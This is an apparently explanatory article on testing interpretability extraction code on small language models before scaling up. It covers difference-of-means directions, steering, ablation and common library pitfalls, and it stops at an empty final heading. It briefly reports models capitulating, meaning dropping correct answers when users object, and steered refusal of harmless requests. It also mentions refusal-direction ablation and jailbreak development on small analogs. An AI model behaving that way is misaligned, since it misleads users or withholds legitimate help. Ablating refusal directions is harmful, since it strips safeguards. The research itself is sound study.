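# Testing interpretability extraction code on small language models before scaling up

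## What a small-model pilot tests

Interpretability research studies how a language model arrives at its output by examining the numbers the model computes along the way. This takes a lot of computing power on a large model, so researchers often begin with a pilot, which is a first run of the experiment on a small model. A typical pilot runs an extraction script on a model with about 0.5 billion (0.5B) parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. Once the script works, the researcher runs it on the larger model they want to learn about, which may have 7B or 70B parameters. The switch can take very little work. NNsight, a Python library for reading and editing a model's internal numbers, needs one extra argument to send the same code to a remote server, and the forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* recommends this for moving up to Llama 70B.

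Researchers use small-model pilots to check their code and get initial qualitative results. They check that the code reads the intended layer and token, and that it finds an effect known to be present. The qualitative results are whether the effect under study exists, which sign it has and how the experimental conditions rank. Few people would expect the exact figures from a 0.5B model to hold at 70B, but researchers hope the qualitative results will, at least within a model family (models from one developer that share a name and generation and differ mainly in size).

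### Activations and directions

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines this vector after a given layer as the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers have added so far. An activation is the value of the vector at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. The vector's length is the model's width. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, but their widths are 1,536 and 3,584.

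A direction is a vector in activation space that represents a concept or behaviour. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means, the average activation on one class of prompts minus the average on another. For example, in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compute a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

Three coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model produces these activations for four film reviews:

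| Review | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| positive | (5, 2, 3) | 6.00 |
| positive | (3, 2, 3) | 4.67 |
| negative | (2, 0, 2) | 2.67 |
| negative | (2, 2, 0) | 2.00 |

The positive mean is (4, 2, 3) and the negative mean is (2, 1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives the unit direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Each score in the last column is an activation's projection onto this direction, calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. A new review with activation (4, 1, 3) scores (8 + 1 + 6)/3 = 5. The class means score 5.33 and 2.33, and the new review counts as positive because its score is above their midpoint, 3.83.

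The cosine between two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite. It is the sum of the coordinate products divided by the product of the two lengths. If a second recipe had produced (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, the products would sum to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the cosine would be 4/9, or 0.44. How much agreement that shows depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B. So 0.44 is no evidence of agreement in this example, but it would be strong agreement in a real model.

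Researchers usually measure how well a direction separates two classes with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the table, every positive scores above every negative, so the AUROC is 1, but this is inflated because the same four reviews were used to define the direction. If four new reviews were scored, with the positives at 5 and 3 and the negatives at 4 and 2, three of the four positive-negative pairs would be in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

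Two further operations change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. For example, adding (2, 1, 2) to the negative activation (2, 2, 0) gives (4, 3, 2) and raises its score from 2 to 5. Ablation subtracts the activation's component along the direction, so (4, 1, 3) becomes (0.67, −0.67, −0.33), which scores zero. The researcher then checks whether the output changes. When Armstrong and colleagues steered two small models with their own refusal directions, Llama-3.2-1B refused 53% of harmless requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 77%.

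### Why the code check carries over and the answer may not

Models of one family usually run through the same library code, with width and layer count as settings, so a mistake in that code, or in a script's assumptions about it, appears at every size. For example, the Hugging Face transformers library can return a model's hidden states as a list. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that in the library's Qwen2 and Llama implementations, the first entry is the embedding, before any layer has run, and the last entry has already passed through a final normalisation that the earlier entries have not. A script that treats the last entry as an ordinary layer's output is wrong at both 0.5B and 70B, but finding the error at 0.5B takes less compute.

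This is only mostly true, because large models sometimes require different tooling. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used TransformerLens, an interpretability library, to read Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but attached its own functions to the layers of a 32B DeepSeek model. Its validation record lists passes for extraction and patching (overwriting an activation) on the 7B and 8B models, but only for log-probabilities and determinism on the 32B model. Armstrong and colleagues ran their 70B and 72B models in 4-bit precision, which added a source of rounding error that a full-precision pilot would not have.

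Results from a small model are not guaranteed to hold in a larger one. The Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were pretrained separately, and a direction from one can't simply be copied to another because the vectors have different numbers of entries and their coordinates don't correspond. The finding that a direction exists and has some effect might still carry over.

Two studies of capitulation, a model's habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects, show that a small-model pilot can validate extraction code without predicting what larger models will show. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a capitulation direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. As a positive control, they used the same code to extract a direction known to exist, the difference between prompts with and without an objection. The control reached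 an AUROC of 1.000 in both models, while capitulation reached 0.582 and 0.548, below their preset threshold of 0.70 for a usable direction. The code therefore worked, but it found no usable capitulation direction. This result would have been misleading as a forecast for larger models, because Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) later found directions that passed the same threshold at 7B, 8B and 14B, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*.

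Two models that look interchangeable as pilots can also produce opposite rankings of the same conditions. In the earlier study, a bare "Are you sure?" made Qwen2.5-1.5B switch to a wrong answer in 49.7% of cases, and an emotional appeal did so in 37.7%. In Llama-3.2-1B the order reversed, at 37.8% and 52.4%. These models differ far more in family than in size, so the reversal is not evidence about scale.

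A null result on the larger model can leave it unclear whether the model lacks the effect or the setup is at fault. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to reproduce a result from Anthropic's Claude models, which could sometimes name a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. Pilot runs on smaller models helped to choose layer 84 of 126 for the injection. The 405B model then met the full criterion in 0 of 400 trials. Strong injections did make it name the concept amid gibberish, so the injected vector was clearly reaching the model. But the paper could not rule out that 8-bit rounding of the weights, or a small difference in the injection code, had produced the null result.

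### Three senses of "recoverable"

Researchers who call a concept recoverable from a model's activations may mean any of three things:

1. Separation: a direction computed on some examples also separates held-out examples, ones that played no part in computing it.
2. Arrangement: the distances among many concepts come out the same when someone repeats the extraction, with other prompts or in another model.
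3. Control: steering or ablating the direction changes the model's behaviour.

Arrangement is the easiest to compare across sizes, because the models' vectors don't need to have the same width. Ten emotion vectors yield 45 pairwise distances whether each vector has 1,000 coordinates or 4,000, so a researcher can compare one model's table of distances (its dissimilarity matrix) with another's. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for twelve models from 1B to 8B. The smallest, the base version of Gemma-3 1B, shows a problem that can arise at the low end of that range. Its anisotropy, the average cosine between activations of unrelated sentences, is 0.997. Nearly all its activations point the same way, which leaves very little room for differences between concepts.

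A direction can separate two kinds of prompt perfectly without controlling how the model responds to them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2-2B fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and fifty about real ones. The difference of means between the two sets separated them with an AUROC of 1.000. If that direction controlled whether the model answered, steering along it should have made the model decline more questions about invented things, but the model declined fewer. The team built a second separating direction from the output vectors of cautious and confident opening words. It worked only in part, and steering with it cut fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%. For output format, however, a single direction in the same model both separated two formats and, when added, switched every response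 from one to the other.

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from opening words and measured its cosine with the word-based separating direction. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from 1B to 9B, which they take as a stable signature of the gap between detecting and steering. But the word lists behind the two directions overlap, with "I" and "The" on matching sides of both and "It" on opposite sides. If the output vectors of all the words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real output vectors are neither, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that much of the agreement across sizes could come from the choice of words. Models with similar cosines also responded differently to steering. Gemma 2-9B, at 0.13, resisted the steering that had worked on the 2B model.

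The gap also appears in larger models. Sadeghi and Becker compared the best separating direction with the best steering direction for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from 8B to 12B, and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Their explanation is that a direction can separate well by using anything that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model is easy to steer along it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ablated small sets of learned features in a 9B Gemma model. Ablating features that mattered both to a truth-detecting direction and to the model's own output changed the answer in up to 27% of cases. Ablating features that mattered only to the detecting direction changed it in 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

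### The case for carry-over, and the doubt

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that laboratories should have to release small "analog" versions of their largest models. They are optimistic that small-model findings will generalise, because internal representations become more alike as models grow and capabilities improve smoothly with size. They expect a steering intervention found in a 1B-parameter model to keep working at 70B or even 700B.

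Neither reason fully supports the conclusion. If representations converge with scale, large models should resemble one another, but a 0.5B model may differ substantially from them. A quantity can also rise smoothly with scale and still go from useless to useful somewhere between the pilot and the larger model. The direct demonstrations cited are much narrower than the conclusion. Researchers transferred steering directions from 0.5B to 1.5B and 3B models, and from 1B or 3B to 8B models.

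Extrapolation from small models has succeeded at least once, in an unusual setting. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained models with a built-in concept module, fitted trends to the small ones and used those trends to predict the results of an 8B model. The predicted loss was within 0.11 nats of the actual loss. The paper makes a weaker claim about the interpretability measures, which is that their extrapolated values stayed within their natural ranges. It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary models, which are not designed to be interpretable.

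Practitioners voice the sceptical view more in conversation than in papers. One version is that many small-model results fail on large models, so a pilot raises false hopes. The other is that clean internal structure appears mainly in large models, so a pilot finds nothing and the researcher abandons a real effect. The capitulation studies fit the second version.

Published results on transferring directions between models also conflict. Armstrong and colleagues cite one study in which directions transferred across four model families changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. They cite another in which steering across architectures worked for most concepts above roughly 1.7B parameters and got worse below that size. They found no such drop in their own two smallest target models, which had 1B and 1.5B parameters.

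## Choosing the pilot model and sizing the run

The ideal pilot model would differ from the larger model only in size. No real pair meets that standard, but a researcher can get close by matching the model family and generation, tokenizer, chat format, training stage and attention type.

The pilot model's generation matters because developers change much more than size between releases. For example, the Qwen2.5 tokenizer has about 152,000 entries and the Qwen3.5 tokenizer has about 248,000. The two can split the same word differently, so a script that reads the last token of a person's name may get the whole name in one model and only the final syllable in the other.

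Prompts for chat models wrap each message in a template of special markers, and the last token of the prompt is usually one of those markers. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, which writes out reasoning before the answer, and its effect can depend on model size. Qwen reports that on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, thinking lowers the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B from 52.1 to 44.0 but raises that of Qwen3.5-2B from 61.2 to 78.6. A pilot comparing the two modes on the 0.8B model would therefore predict the wrong direction of the effect for the 2B model.

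Training stage is easier to match, because Qwen offers the 0.8B model in both base and chat versions. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so a base pilot model reveals little about refusal in a chat model.

### Families with a model in range

| Pilot model | Larger relatives | Main attraction | Main drawback |
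|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5B to 72B | Separately pretrained sizes over a wide range | Older generation |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2B, 4B, 9B | Recent, with a permissive licence | Unusual attention in 18 of 24 layers |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3B; Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Close relative of the 8B | Not independent of the 8B |
| Pythia-1B | 1.4B to 12B | Same training data at every size | No chat versions |

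Gemma-3 1B is also in range, though its extreme anisotropy makes it an awkward choice for measuring geometry.

EleutherAI built Pythia for comparing models of different sizes. It trained every model on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two Pythia models can't come from the data. But Pythia has only base models, which rules out most work on refusal or capitulation. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 family, which has chat versions and includes a 1B model.

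Qwen3.5 needs extra care, even at small sizes, because three of every four layers use linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens, whereas ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one. Code that reads the residual stream works on every layer, but code that reads ordinary attention patterns works on only six of the 0.8B model's 24 layers.

The mixture of attention types also makes it harder to match layers across model sizes. Qwen's 0.8B and 2B models have 24 layers, while its 4B and 9B models have 32. Layer 9 of 24 and layer 12 of 32 are both 37.5% of the way through, but layer 9 uses linear attention and layer 12 uses ordinary attention. Comparing the 0.8B and 2B models avoids this problem because their layers correspond one to one and only the width changes, from 1,024 to 2,048.

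A small model's total parameter count can also mislead, because the table that turns tokens into vectors makes up a larger share of it. In the 0.8B model, this table has 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers, or about 254 million parameters, which is nearly a third of the model. The corresponding table makes up about 11% of the 9B model.

### The descent of the small Llama models

Llama 3.2 1B is easy to obtain, although Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* download page requires users to share their contact information. Its origin is a bigger concern. According to the release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, or removing parts of the network, in a single round. Meta then trained them to match the token-by-token outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a technique called distillation, to recover some of the lost performance. The chat versions went through rounds of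 instruction training afterwards.

If ten emotion vectors have the same arrangement in Llama 1B, 3B and 8B, that is closer to one observation than three. Meta did not train the three models separately, so the two small ones may have kept the arrangement from the 8B model. The same agreement among Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 7B would be stronger evidence that training tends to produce this arrangement, though still not fully independent, because one developer made all three.

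For a study of Llama 3.1 8B alone, the shared origin is an advantage, because a model pruned from it should be a better stand-in than an unrelated model of the same size. It becomes a problem when the result is offered as evidence about scale in general. Upadhyay and colleagues base their optimism about small models partly on a study that transferred seven steering directions from 1B or 3B Llama models to an 8B model. Those small models were almost certainly the pruned ones, since the Llama 3 series has no others at those sizes, and their relationship to the larger model could explain much of the transfer's success.

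### Attention type and concentrated circuits

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the match determines how much of each earlier token's value it copies. In multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

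Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this choice affects a model's circuits more than its size does. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a particular task. The study compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention. It ablated attention heads, most important first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance on three tasks:

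- Name tracking: completing "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".
- Copying: continuing a random sequence that has appeared earlier in the prompt.
- Factual recall: completing statements such as "The capital of France is".

| Model | Name tracking | Copying | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
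| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall column uses only facts that every model in the family could recall. The entry for Qwen2.5-0.5B is in doubt because the paper reports eight ablations in its text but one in its table.

The gap between the families is large, but comparing these six models can't show that attention type causes it. Every model with multi-head attention is a Pythia and every model with grouped query attention is a Qwen2.5, so the study has two data points for this question. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped queries. The prompts also differed, with Pythia given plain sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 given questions.

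The counts may not be in the same units either. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share each one, which is half the layer, while one ablation in Pythia-1.4B removes only one of 16 heads. If each Qwen ablation removed a whole group, six ablations on the copying task would affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 that Pythia-1.4B needed. The gap in factual recall would remain after this correction, at 6 query heads against 50.

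The two larger Qwen models raise a further worry, because their most important head is in the first layer for both name tracking and factual recall. Ablating a head that early could disrupt the processing of any text. The control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out.

For a pilot, the comparison within Qwen2.5 is more useful because it doesn't depend on attention type. The most important head for name tracking is in layer 23 of the 0.5B model but layer 0 of the 1.5B and 7B models. For factual recall, it moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Ablating all the heads in layer 0 cuts factual accuracy by 36% at 0.5B, 97% at 1.5B and 93% at 7B. A researcher who used the 0.5B model to decide which layer to examine in the 7B model would have chosen the wrong layer for both tasks.

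Matching the attention type is still sensible. It usually takes no extra work, since most families use one type throughout, and it removes one possible explanation if the pilot and the larger model give different results.

### Memory and storage

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At four bytes each (float32), a 0.5B model takes 2 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At two bytes each (bfloat16), a 72B model takes 144 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics card can hold. Running the model needs additional memory.

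Storing the residual stream takes

prompts × token positions × layers × width × bytes per number.

Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers of width 896, so storing its activations in float32 for 2,000 prompts at one token position takes 2,000 × 1 × 24 × 896 × 4 bytes, or about 172 MB. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers of width 8,192, so the same run takes about 5.2 GB, which is about 30 times as much space for a model with 144 times the parameters.

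The number of token positions saved has a much larger effect. If each prompt has 200 tokens and the script saves all of them, the small model's activations grow to 34 GB and the large model's to 1.05 TB. The same script can run without trouble in the pilot and fill the disk on the larger model.

*Confidence Without Cause* estimated that storing activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would take up to 1.57 TB, even in two-byte numbers and at only two positions per prompt, so the team extracted one part of the model at a time. Residual vectors for the benchmark's 620 prompts account for only about 0.57 GB of that across both models. The estimate must include far more, perhaps the outputs of individual heads and other intermediate values, but the paper does not itemise it.

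Rerunning the model often takes fewer resources than storing activations at every position. In the same paper, one pass through Qwen2.5-7B took 0.343 seconds, so 2,000 prompts would take about 11 minutes. It makes sense to save only the one or two positions the analysis needs and rerun the model later for any others.

### Enough examples of both classes

A difference of means needs examples of both classes, and a small model may rarely produce one of the classes. If a behaviour occurs in half of all responses, collecting 200 examples with it and 200 without takes about 400 prompts. If it occurs in 2% of responses, collecting the same number takes about 10,000 prompts.

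When the two classes are correct and incorrect answers, sampling several answers to each question helps collect examples of both. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts include at least one correct and one incorrect answer is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance is 99% at *p* = 0.5, but 34% at *p* = 0.05 and 8% at *p* = 0.01.

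*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studies whether directions for correctness actually track a model's opinion of its own answers. For each question, the study needed one correct and one incorrect answer, both confidently judged by the model. The same 5,549 maths questions gave 2,307 usable pairs in Qwen2.5-7B but only 362 in OLMo-3-7B. OLMo gave both kinds of answer to only 1,584 of the questions, and the confidence requirement removed 77% of those, compared with 15% for Qwen. Because two models of equal size can differ sixfold in how much data they supply, usable examples are worth counting before extracting anything.

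Lu also used a small model to choose the questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B attempted 16,700 problems eight times each, and Lu dropped those it always solved and those that drew the longest responses. Dropping the always-solved problems takes little compute and removes questions that are probably too easy for larger models to get wrong.

Very low accuracy can also make failures hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 11.9% in thinking mode, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its failures are probably responses that never gave a readable answer. A direction computed from these successes and failures might separate finished responses from unfinished ones and have little to do with correctness.

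Choosing easier questions for the small model would fix this, but then the pilot and the larger model would be tested on different questions. To avoid this, Venkatesh analysed each model twice, once on all the facts it could recall and once on only the facts that every model in its family could recall. The smallest model limits the size of the shared set. Pythia-6.9B could recall 357 facts, but Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B could both recall only 84 of those. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 ablations on its full set of facts but 93 on the shared set.

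### Small analogs of closed models

Researchers outside the developer usually can't run a proper pilot for a closed model, because there is no open model from the same family. A proposal from Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian would require any laboratory that released a frontier model to publish the weights of a small analog within one to three months. The laboratory would distil the analog from the frontier model, using a similar architecture and the same training data and objectives. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters, so for a trillion-parameter model it would have 5B to 50B, which is larger than the pilots discussed here.

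They argue that this would let many more people do safety research without forcing laboratories to reveal their main models. They put the cost of an 8B analog at $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. That looks too low if the analog must train on the same data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Even at the full theoretical speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, the 5,700 chip-hours they budget for would cover only about 0.4 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Covering that many would raise the training cost from $70,053 to roughly $2.5 million, and more in practice because chips run well below full speed. Still, this is a few percent of a frontier budget, so the proposal doesn't depend on the lower figure.

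Upadhyay and colleagues also discuss the objections that an analog might expose trade secrets, take customers from the main model, or draw political attention away from other safety rules. They answer the first two with the cap on size, the delay before release and limits on the analog's capabilities. They answer the third by saying the policy should add to other rules, not replace them.

The risk of misuse is harder to address. Attackers could use an analog to develop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The proposal calls for security assessments before release, but the more faithfully an analog represents the frontier model, the more likely attacks developed on it are to work on the original.

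They also concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale, and that research on transferring interventions is young. Distillation doesn't remove this doubt, because it trains the analog to match the larger model's outputs, and two models can give similar outputs even if their activations are structured differently. They propose continued testing with the laboratories' help, which would be essential because only the laboratory could check whether a direction found in the analog also exists in the closed model.

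## Checking that the code reads the right activations

Most extraction errors don't stop the script from returning vectors of the right length. The vectors may even separate two classes, because neighbouring tokens and layers carry much of the same information. To find these errors, a researcher can follow a few prompts through the code, from text to saved file, and compare each step's output with an answer worked out in advance.

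### Prompt formatting and tokenization

Many chat templates, including Llama's, put a start token at the beginning of the text. If a script turns the template into text and then tokenizes it with default settings, the tokenizer can add a second start token. The model still replies sensibly, but every later token moves one position along. In "The capital of France is", "France" is at position 4 if there is one start token at position 0, but a second start token puts "of" there instead. Counting the start tokens in each tokenized prompt catches this error. Llama prompts should have one, and Qwen2.5 prompts should have none because the Qwen2.5 tokenizer doesn't add one.

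TransformerLens can change the token count. According to the reference page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, a forward pass on text adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. The library's generation function ignores this setting and keeps the model's own format. A script that gives the same text to both functions could read activations from one prompt and collect replies to a slightly different one. Converting the text to token IDs once and passing those IDs to both functions avoids the problem.

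The end of the prompt also needs checking. Chat templates have an option to append the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the last token belongs to the end of the user's message, so the activation comes from the wrong point. Decoding the last five tokens of a few prompts shows whether the marker is there. Llama 3.2's template can also insert the current date into the system message, so the same script may produce different prompts on different days.

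Finding a word in the middle of a prompt is harder. Tokenizers treat "hello", "Hello" and "hello" with a space before it as different tokens, and two pieces of text tokenized separately may not give the same tokens as the whole. A script that finds a name by counting the tokens in the text before it can therefore be off by one or more tokens. According to TransformerLens, most off-by-one position errors come from a start token added to a fragment. A script can check for these errors by decoding the token at the chosen position in every prompt and comparing it with the intended word.

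Some tokenizers, including OLMo's, add an end-of-text token. TransformerLens removes it, but a script that uses the Hugging Face library directly has to remove it itself, or its "last token" will be the end-of-text token.

### Padding

The rows in a batch of prompts must be the same length, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Suppose three prompts have 5, 8 and 12 tokens. With padding on the right, the last column holds a real token only for the third prompt. A common fix is to find each prompt's last real token by counting its real tokens and subtracting one, which gives positions 4, 7 and 11.

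With left padding, the last column is correct for all three prompts, but the fix now reads the wrong positions. In the first row it reads position 4, which is padding, and in the second it reads position 7, which is only the fourth real token. A single script can encounter both left and right padding, because TransformerLens uses the tokenizer's default side for forward passes but forces left padding when it generates from a batch of texts.

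The symptom is that a prompt's vector depends on which other prompts share its batch. You can test for this by running a few prompts of different lengths alone and then together in one batch. In float32, the two sets of vectors should match almost exactly in direction and magnitude.

### Altered weights

TransformerLens can modify a model's weights to make them easier to analyse. The older loader did this automatically. TransformerBridge, the new loader announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 17 April 2026), keeps the original Hugging Face weights unless the researcher turns on compatibility mode. A script can therefore give different activations for the same model and prompt depending on which loader it uses.

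One of the modifications, centring, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, so the coordinates of each activation sum to zero. In the film-review example, the positive mean (4, 2, 3) becomes (1, −1, 0) and the negative mean (2, 1, 1) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Their difference changes from (2, 1, 2) to (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), and the cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.27. The effect is usually much smaller in a real model, because centring removes one of a thousand or more dimensions.

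Centring leaves the predictions unchanged in models such as Pythia, whose normalisation layers subtract the mean anyway. The normalisation layers in Llama and Qwen don't subtract the mean, so centring would change those models' predictions and the code should skip it.

A useful test is to run the same token IDs through TransformerLens and the plain Hugging Face model, then compare the log-probabilities of the next token. Raw scores (logits) are less suitable because another TransformerLens modification shifts them all by the same amount without affecting the probabilities. The activations need a separate comparison, because centring a Pythia model changes them but not its predictions.

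When the predictions don't match, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends turning on compatibility mode with weight processing disabled. If the mismatch disappears, the weight processing caused it. The same page warns against turning the mode on twice, which is easy to do by rerunning a notebook cell. The change overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires reloading the model.

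### Numerical precision

Researchers often run models in 16-bit numbers to save memory. In one common format, float16, the largest possible value is 65,504. Anything bigger becomes infinity, and later arithmetic can turn it into NaN ("not a number"), as happened from about layer 12 onward in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Counting infinite and NaN values at every layer catches this. The count has to come before any averaging because some averaging functions skip NaN values, which hides the fault.

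Bfloat16 covers about the same range as float32 but keeps fewer digits. Between 128 and 256, for example, it can represent only whole numbers, so activations of 200.3 and 200.6 become 200 and 201, and a difference of 0.3 becomes 1. Converting to float32 before averaging prevents further rounding but can't restore the lost digits.

Rounding can also change what a model does. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran one model, which they don't name, in float32, bfloat16 and float16, and compared the labels given to its replies, such as "kept the correct answer" or "switched to a wrong one". They had decided in advance to accept a 16-bit format only if at least 95% of its labels matched those from float32. For bfloat16 88.4% matched, and for float16 89.6%, so they ran the whole study in float32.

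The disagreement probably arose because the model always chose the highest-scoring next token. A tiny rounding difference can reverse a near tie, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. Some of the disagreement may also have come from the language model that graded the replies, since the paper doesn't report how often the grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same reply again.

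If the changed labels split evenly between the two directions, the overall switching rate barely changes. If they all change in the same direction, bfloat16 could shift the rate by 11.6 percentage points, more than twice the study's main causal effect of 4.8 points.

Small differences in activations don't guarantee stable labels. In their earlier study of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, Aamir and Bin Adil compared activations on one prompt with those from a float32 run on a CPU. The lowest cosine similarity at any layer was 1.000000 for float32 on an Apple GPU and 0.9757 for bfloat16. The label comparison came from the later study, so the two results can't be compared directly. A 0.5B pilot model is small enough to run in both formats, so researchers can measure label agreement on their own task.

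### Which layer the hook reads

A hook is a function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can copy or change the activations there. TransformerLens calls each layer a block and counts from 0. Because Hugging Face's hidden_states list begins with the embedding, the output of block N is at hidden_states[N+1]. For the 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the positions line up as follows:

| Point in the model | TransformerLens hook | Hugging Face entry |
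|---|---|---|
| Input to block 0 (the embedding) | blocks.0.hook_in | hidden_states[0] |
| Output of block 0 | blocks.0.hook_out | hidden_states[1] |
| Output of block 11 | blocks.11.hook_out | hidden_states[12] |
| Output of block 22 | blocks.22.hook_out | hidden_states[23] |
| Output of block 23 | blocks.23.hook_out | None; hidden_states[24] is normalised |

A script that needs the unnormalised output of the last block has to attach a hook there.

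Papers also number layers differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* reads the output of each block, while Aamir and Bin Adil read the input. If their layer numbers follow the block numbers, the direction they report at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B is at the input of block 19, which is the output of block 18.

Older scripts use different hook names, such as blocks.5.hook_resid_post for what is now blocks.5.hook_out. The TransformerLens page on compatibility mode lists the old names as available only in that mode, but the migration guide shows them working without it. Using the new names avoids this uncertainty.

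A script that hooks Hugging Face layers directly can also read the wrong activations if it was written for an older release. Older releases returned a layer's output inside a tuple, so scripts took element 0 to get the tensor. Newer releases return the tensor itself for many models, so element 0 is the first prompt in the batch. Checking that the captured tensor has the shape prompts × tokens × width catches this error.

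### Comparing two libraries

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* used both libraries because TransformerLens didn't support four of its twelve models. To check that the libraries gave the same activations, the study extracted 21 emotion vectors from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B with each. It compared the output of block 11 with `hidden_states[12]`.

The average cosine similarity between matching vectors was 0.999998, and the lowest was 0.999997. The two tables of distances between emotions had a rank correlation of 0.99999. These results are strong evidence that both libraries read the same point in that model.

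Some errors would pass this test. If the prompts have the wrong format or the script chooses the wrong token, both libraries will reproduce the mistake. The study also subtracted the average of all 21 vectors from each one, so a constant offset in every activation would cancel out. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so an error that doubled every activation would pass too, although it would matter later for choosing a steering strength. The test used one middle layer of one model, so it couldn't reveal the different treatment of the last layer, or a fault specific to one of the four models that TransformerLens didn't support.

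A high cosine similarity can also be misleading by itself, because adjacent layers often have similar activations. It helps to compare the output of block 11 with hidden_states[11], [12] and [13]. The output should match hidden_states[12] almost perfectly and the other two visibly less well.

### Hooks during generation

When a model writes a reply, the library normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so each pass after the first handles only one token. TransformerLens does this by default. With a 30-token prompt and a 20-token reply, a hook runs 20 times. It receives 30 positions the first time and one position on each of the other 19.

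A hook that keeps only its most recent input stores the activation for a token from the reply instead of the prompt. A steering hook that changes a slice at position 25 works on the first pass, but later passes have no position 25, so it does nothing on them without raising an error. A hook that changes the last position steers the end of the prompt and then every new token, which may not be what the researcher wants.

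Printing the shape of the hook's input on every call makes the behaviour clear. Another check is to turn off the stored results and repeat the generation. The reply should stay the same apart from occasional rounding differences. To read activations from the whole conversation, it is simpler to generate the reply first and then run the full text through the model once. TransformerLens has an option that does this for one text at a time.

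### Which token to read

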